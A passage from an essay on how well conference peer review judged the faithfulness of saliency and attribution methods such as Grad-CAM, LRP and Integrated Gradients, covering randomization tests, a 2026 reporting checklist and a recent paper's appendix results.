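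In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence followed up the papers from the 2014 experiment they had run. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but correlated somewhat among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

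These studies measure whether reviewers agree and whether they can predict influence, not whether a saliency method is faithful. Two committees could agree completely about the Grad-CAM paper and both overlook the problem with Guided Grad-CAM. Citations don't measure faithfulness either, because researchers cite the methods they use, and many used Guided Backpropagation because its pictures were clear.

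The experiments set a rough limit on what a reader can infer from acceptance. When a different committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers, the decision contains a lot of chance, which is unrelated to faithfulness or any other quality of a paper. Even perfectly consistent reviewing in 2016 would not have made acceptance a test of faithfulness, because reviewers would still have judged saliency papers mainly by pictures, object location and mathematical properties.

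### What researchers report now

Randomization tests are now a normal part of the evidence for a new saliency method. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They ask researchers to report the result of at least one of the two randomization tests from 2018, and to state whether they kept the signs of the scores and how they processed the map before displaying it. Stating these details would have prevented much of the confusion over Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey also ask for one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, so that the argument doesn't rest only on passing a randomization test.

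Their survey also tabulates each method's results, but these tables are less reliable than the checklist. One lists plain "LRP" as passing, although the common z⁺ version fails. A second, more careful table limits the pass to LRP-ε. That table also lists gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as passing and cites only the 2018 paper, where both had mixed results. It cites the same paper for DeconvNet's failure, but Sixt and colleagues write that Guided Backpropagation was the only modified backpropagation method the 2018 paper had reported as failing.

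The entries for LIME, SHAP and RISE, which estimate importance by changing the input, are blank because the survey found no randomization results to cite for them. Leaving them blank is more useful to a reader than recording a doubtful pass. Sarpong and Commey warn that results depend on the implementation, network and dataset, so a researcher should treat the tables as a list of things to test, not as test results for their own model.

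*Hidden Monotonicity*, from January 2026, shows what reporting looks like when a new method does badly. It splits a trained network into two parts whose weights are never negative, and offers three ways of making maps from them, called SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. These are the similarities between maps before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16, with ranges covering the versions tested:

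| Method | Histograms of gradients | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| SplitCAM | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |

The paper states that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to randomization, and doesn't use the criticisms of the test to dismiss the result. Few papers before 2018 made a method's weaknesses this easy for readers to find. Reporting three measures also mattered, because SSIM alone would have made SplitLRP and DeconvNet look more dependent on the upper layers than DeepLIFT, which is the reverse of what the other two measures show.

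However, only the appendix reports this. The abstract presents SplitLRP and SplitCAM as improvements on the state of the art and doesn't mention the problem. The appendix also says that SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed much more than every established method, especially by rank correlation and SSIM. That is true for SSIM, but nearly all of their rank correlations are higher than the 0.102 for Integrated Gradients. A reviewer could catch this error by comparing the sentence with the table.

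The paper attributes SplitLRP's failure to gradients that grow out of control when no weight is negative. The rank-one argument from 2020 is probably a better explanation, because SplitLRP also sends relevance back through a long series of non-negative matrices. If so, ICML had published an explanation of this new method's problem more than five years earlier. The randomization test still detected the failure, which is a good reason to keep running it even when nobody expects a method to fail.

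### The case for publishing first

A defender of peer review could say that its critics expect too much of it. A few volunteers can't establish in a few weeks whether an explanation method is faithful, and nobody had a good test in 2015. Publication can bring a method to other researchers' attention, in enough detail for them to compare it with others and prove it wrong, as they did with Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

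Sixt and colleagues could test so many methods because the formulas were public and two software packages already implemented most of them. They also thank Avanti Shrikumar, who led the work on DeepLIFT, for help running it. If the developers had kept these methods private until they were sure of them, the field would have learned much less.

A method doesn't need peer review to be public. Sixt and colleagues cited RectGrad only as a preprint, but they tested it in the same way as the methods from journals and main conferences. By then, RectGrad had been public for less than two years, while Excitation Backprop had been in the proceedings of a major conference for about four years and LRP had been in a journal for five. Reviewed publication did not lead to an earlier refutation, because the test had to exist first.

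The defense is more convincing for the critiques. Once NeurIPS had published the randomization tests, an ICLR reviewer could ask for them by name and expect the authors to take the request seriously. A preprint might have had the same effect, but probably more slowly, since authors can more easily ignore a request to run an unreviewed test.

To help readers, a refutation also has to appear in the version they read. The 2018 paper's authors posted their correction on the preprint server and on the page for their code, but the NeurIPS website still carries the original, overstated abstract. Readers who choose the reviewed version over the preprint may therefore miss the correction.
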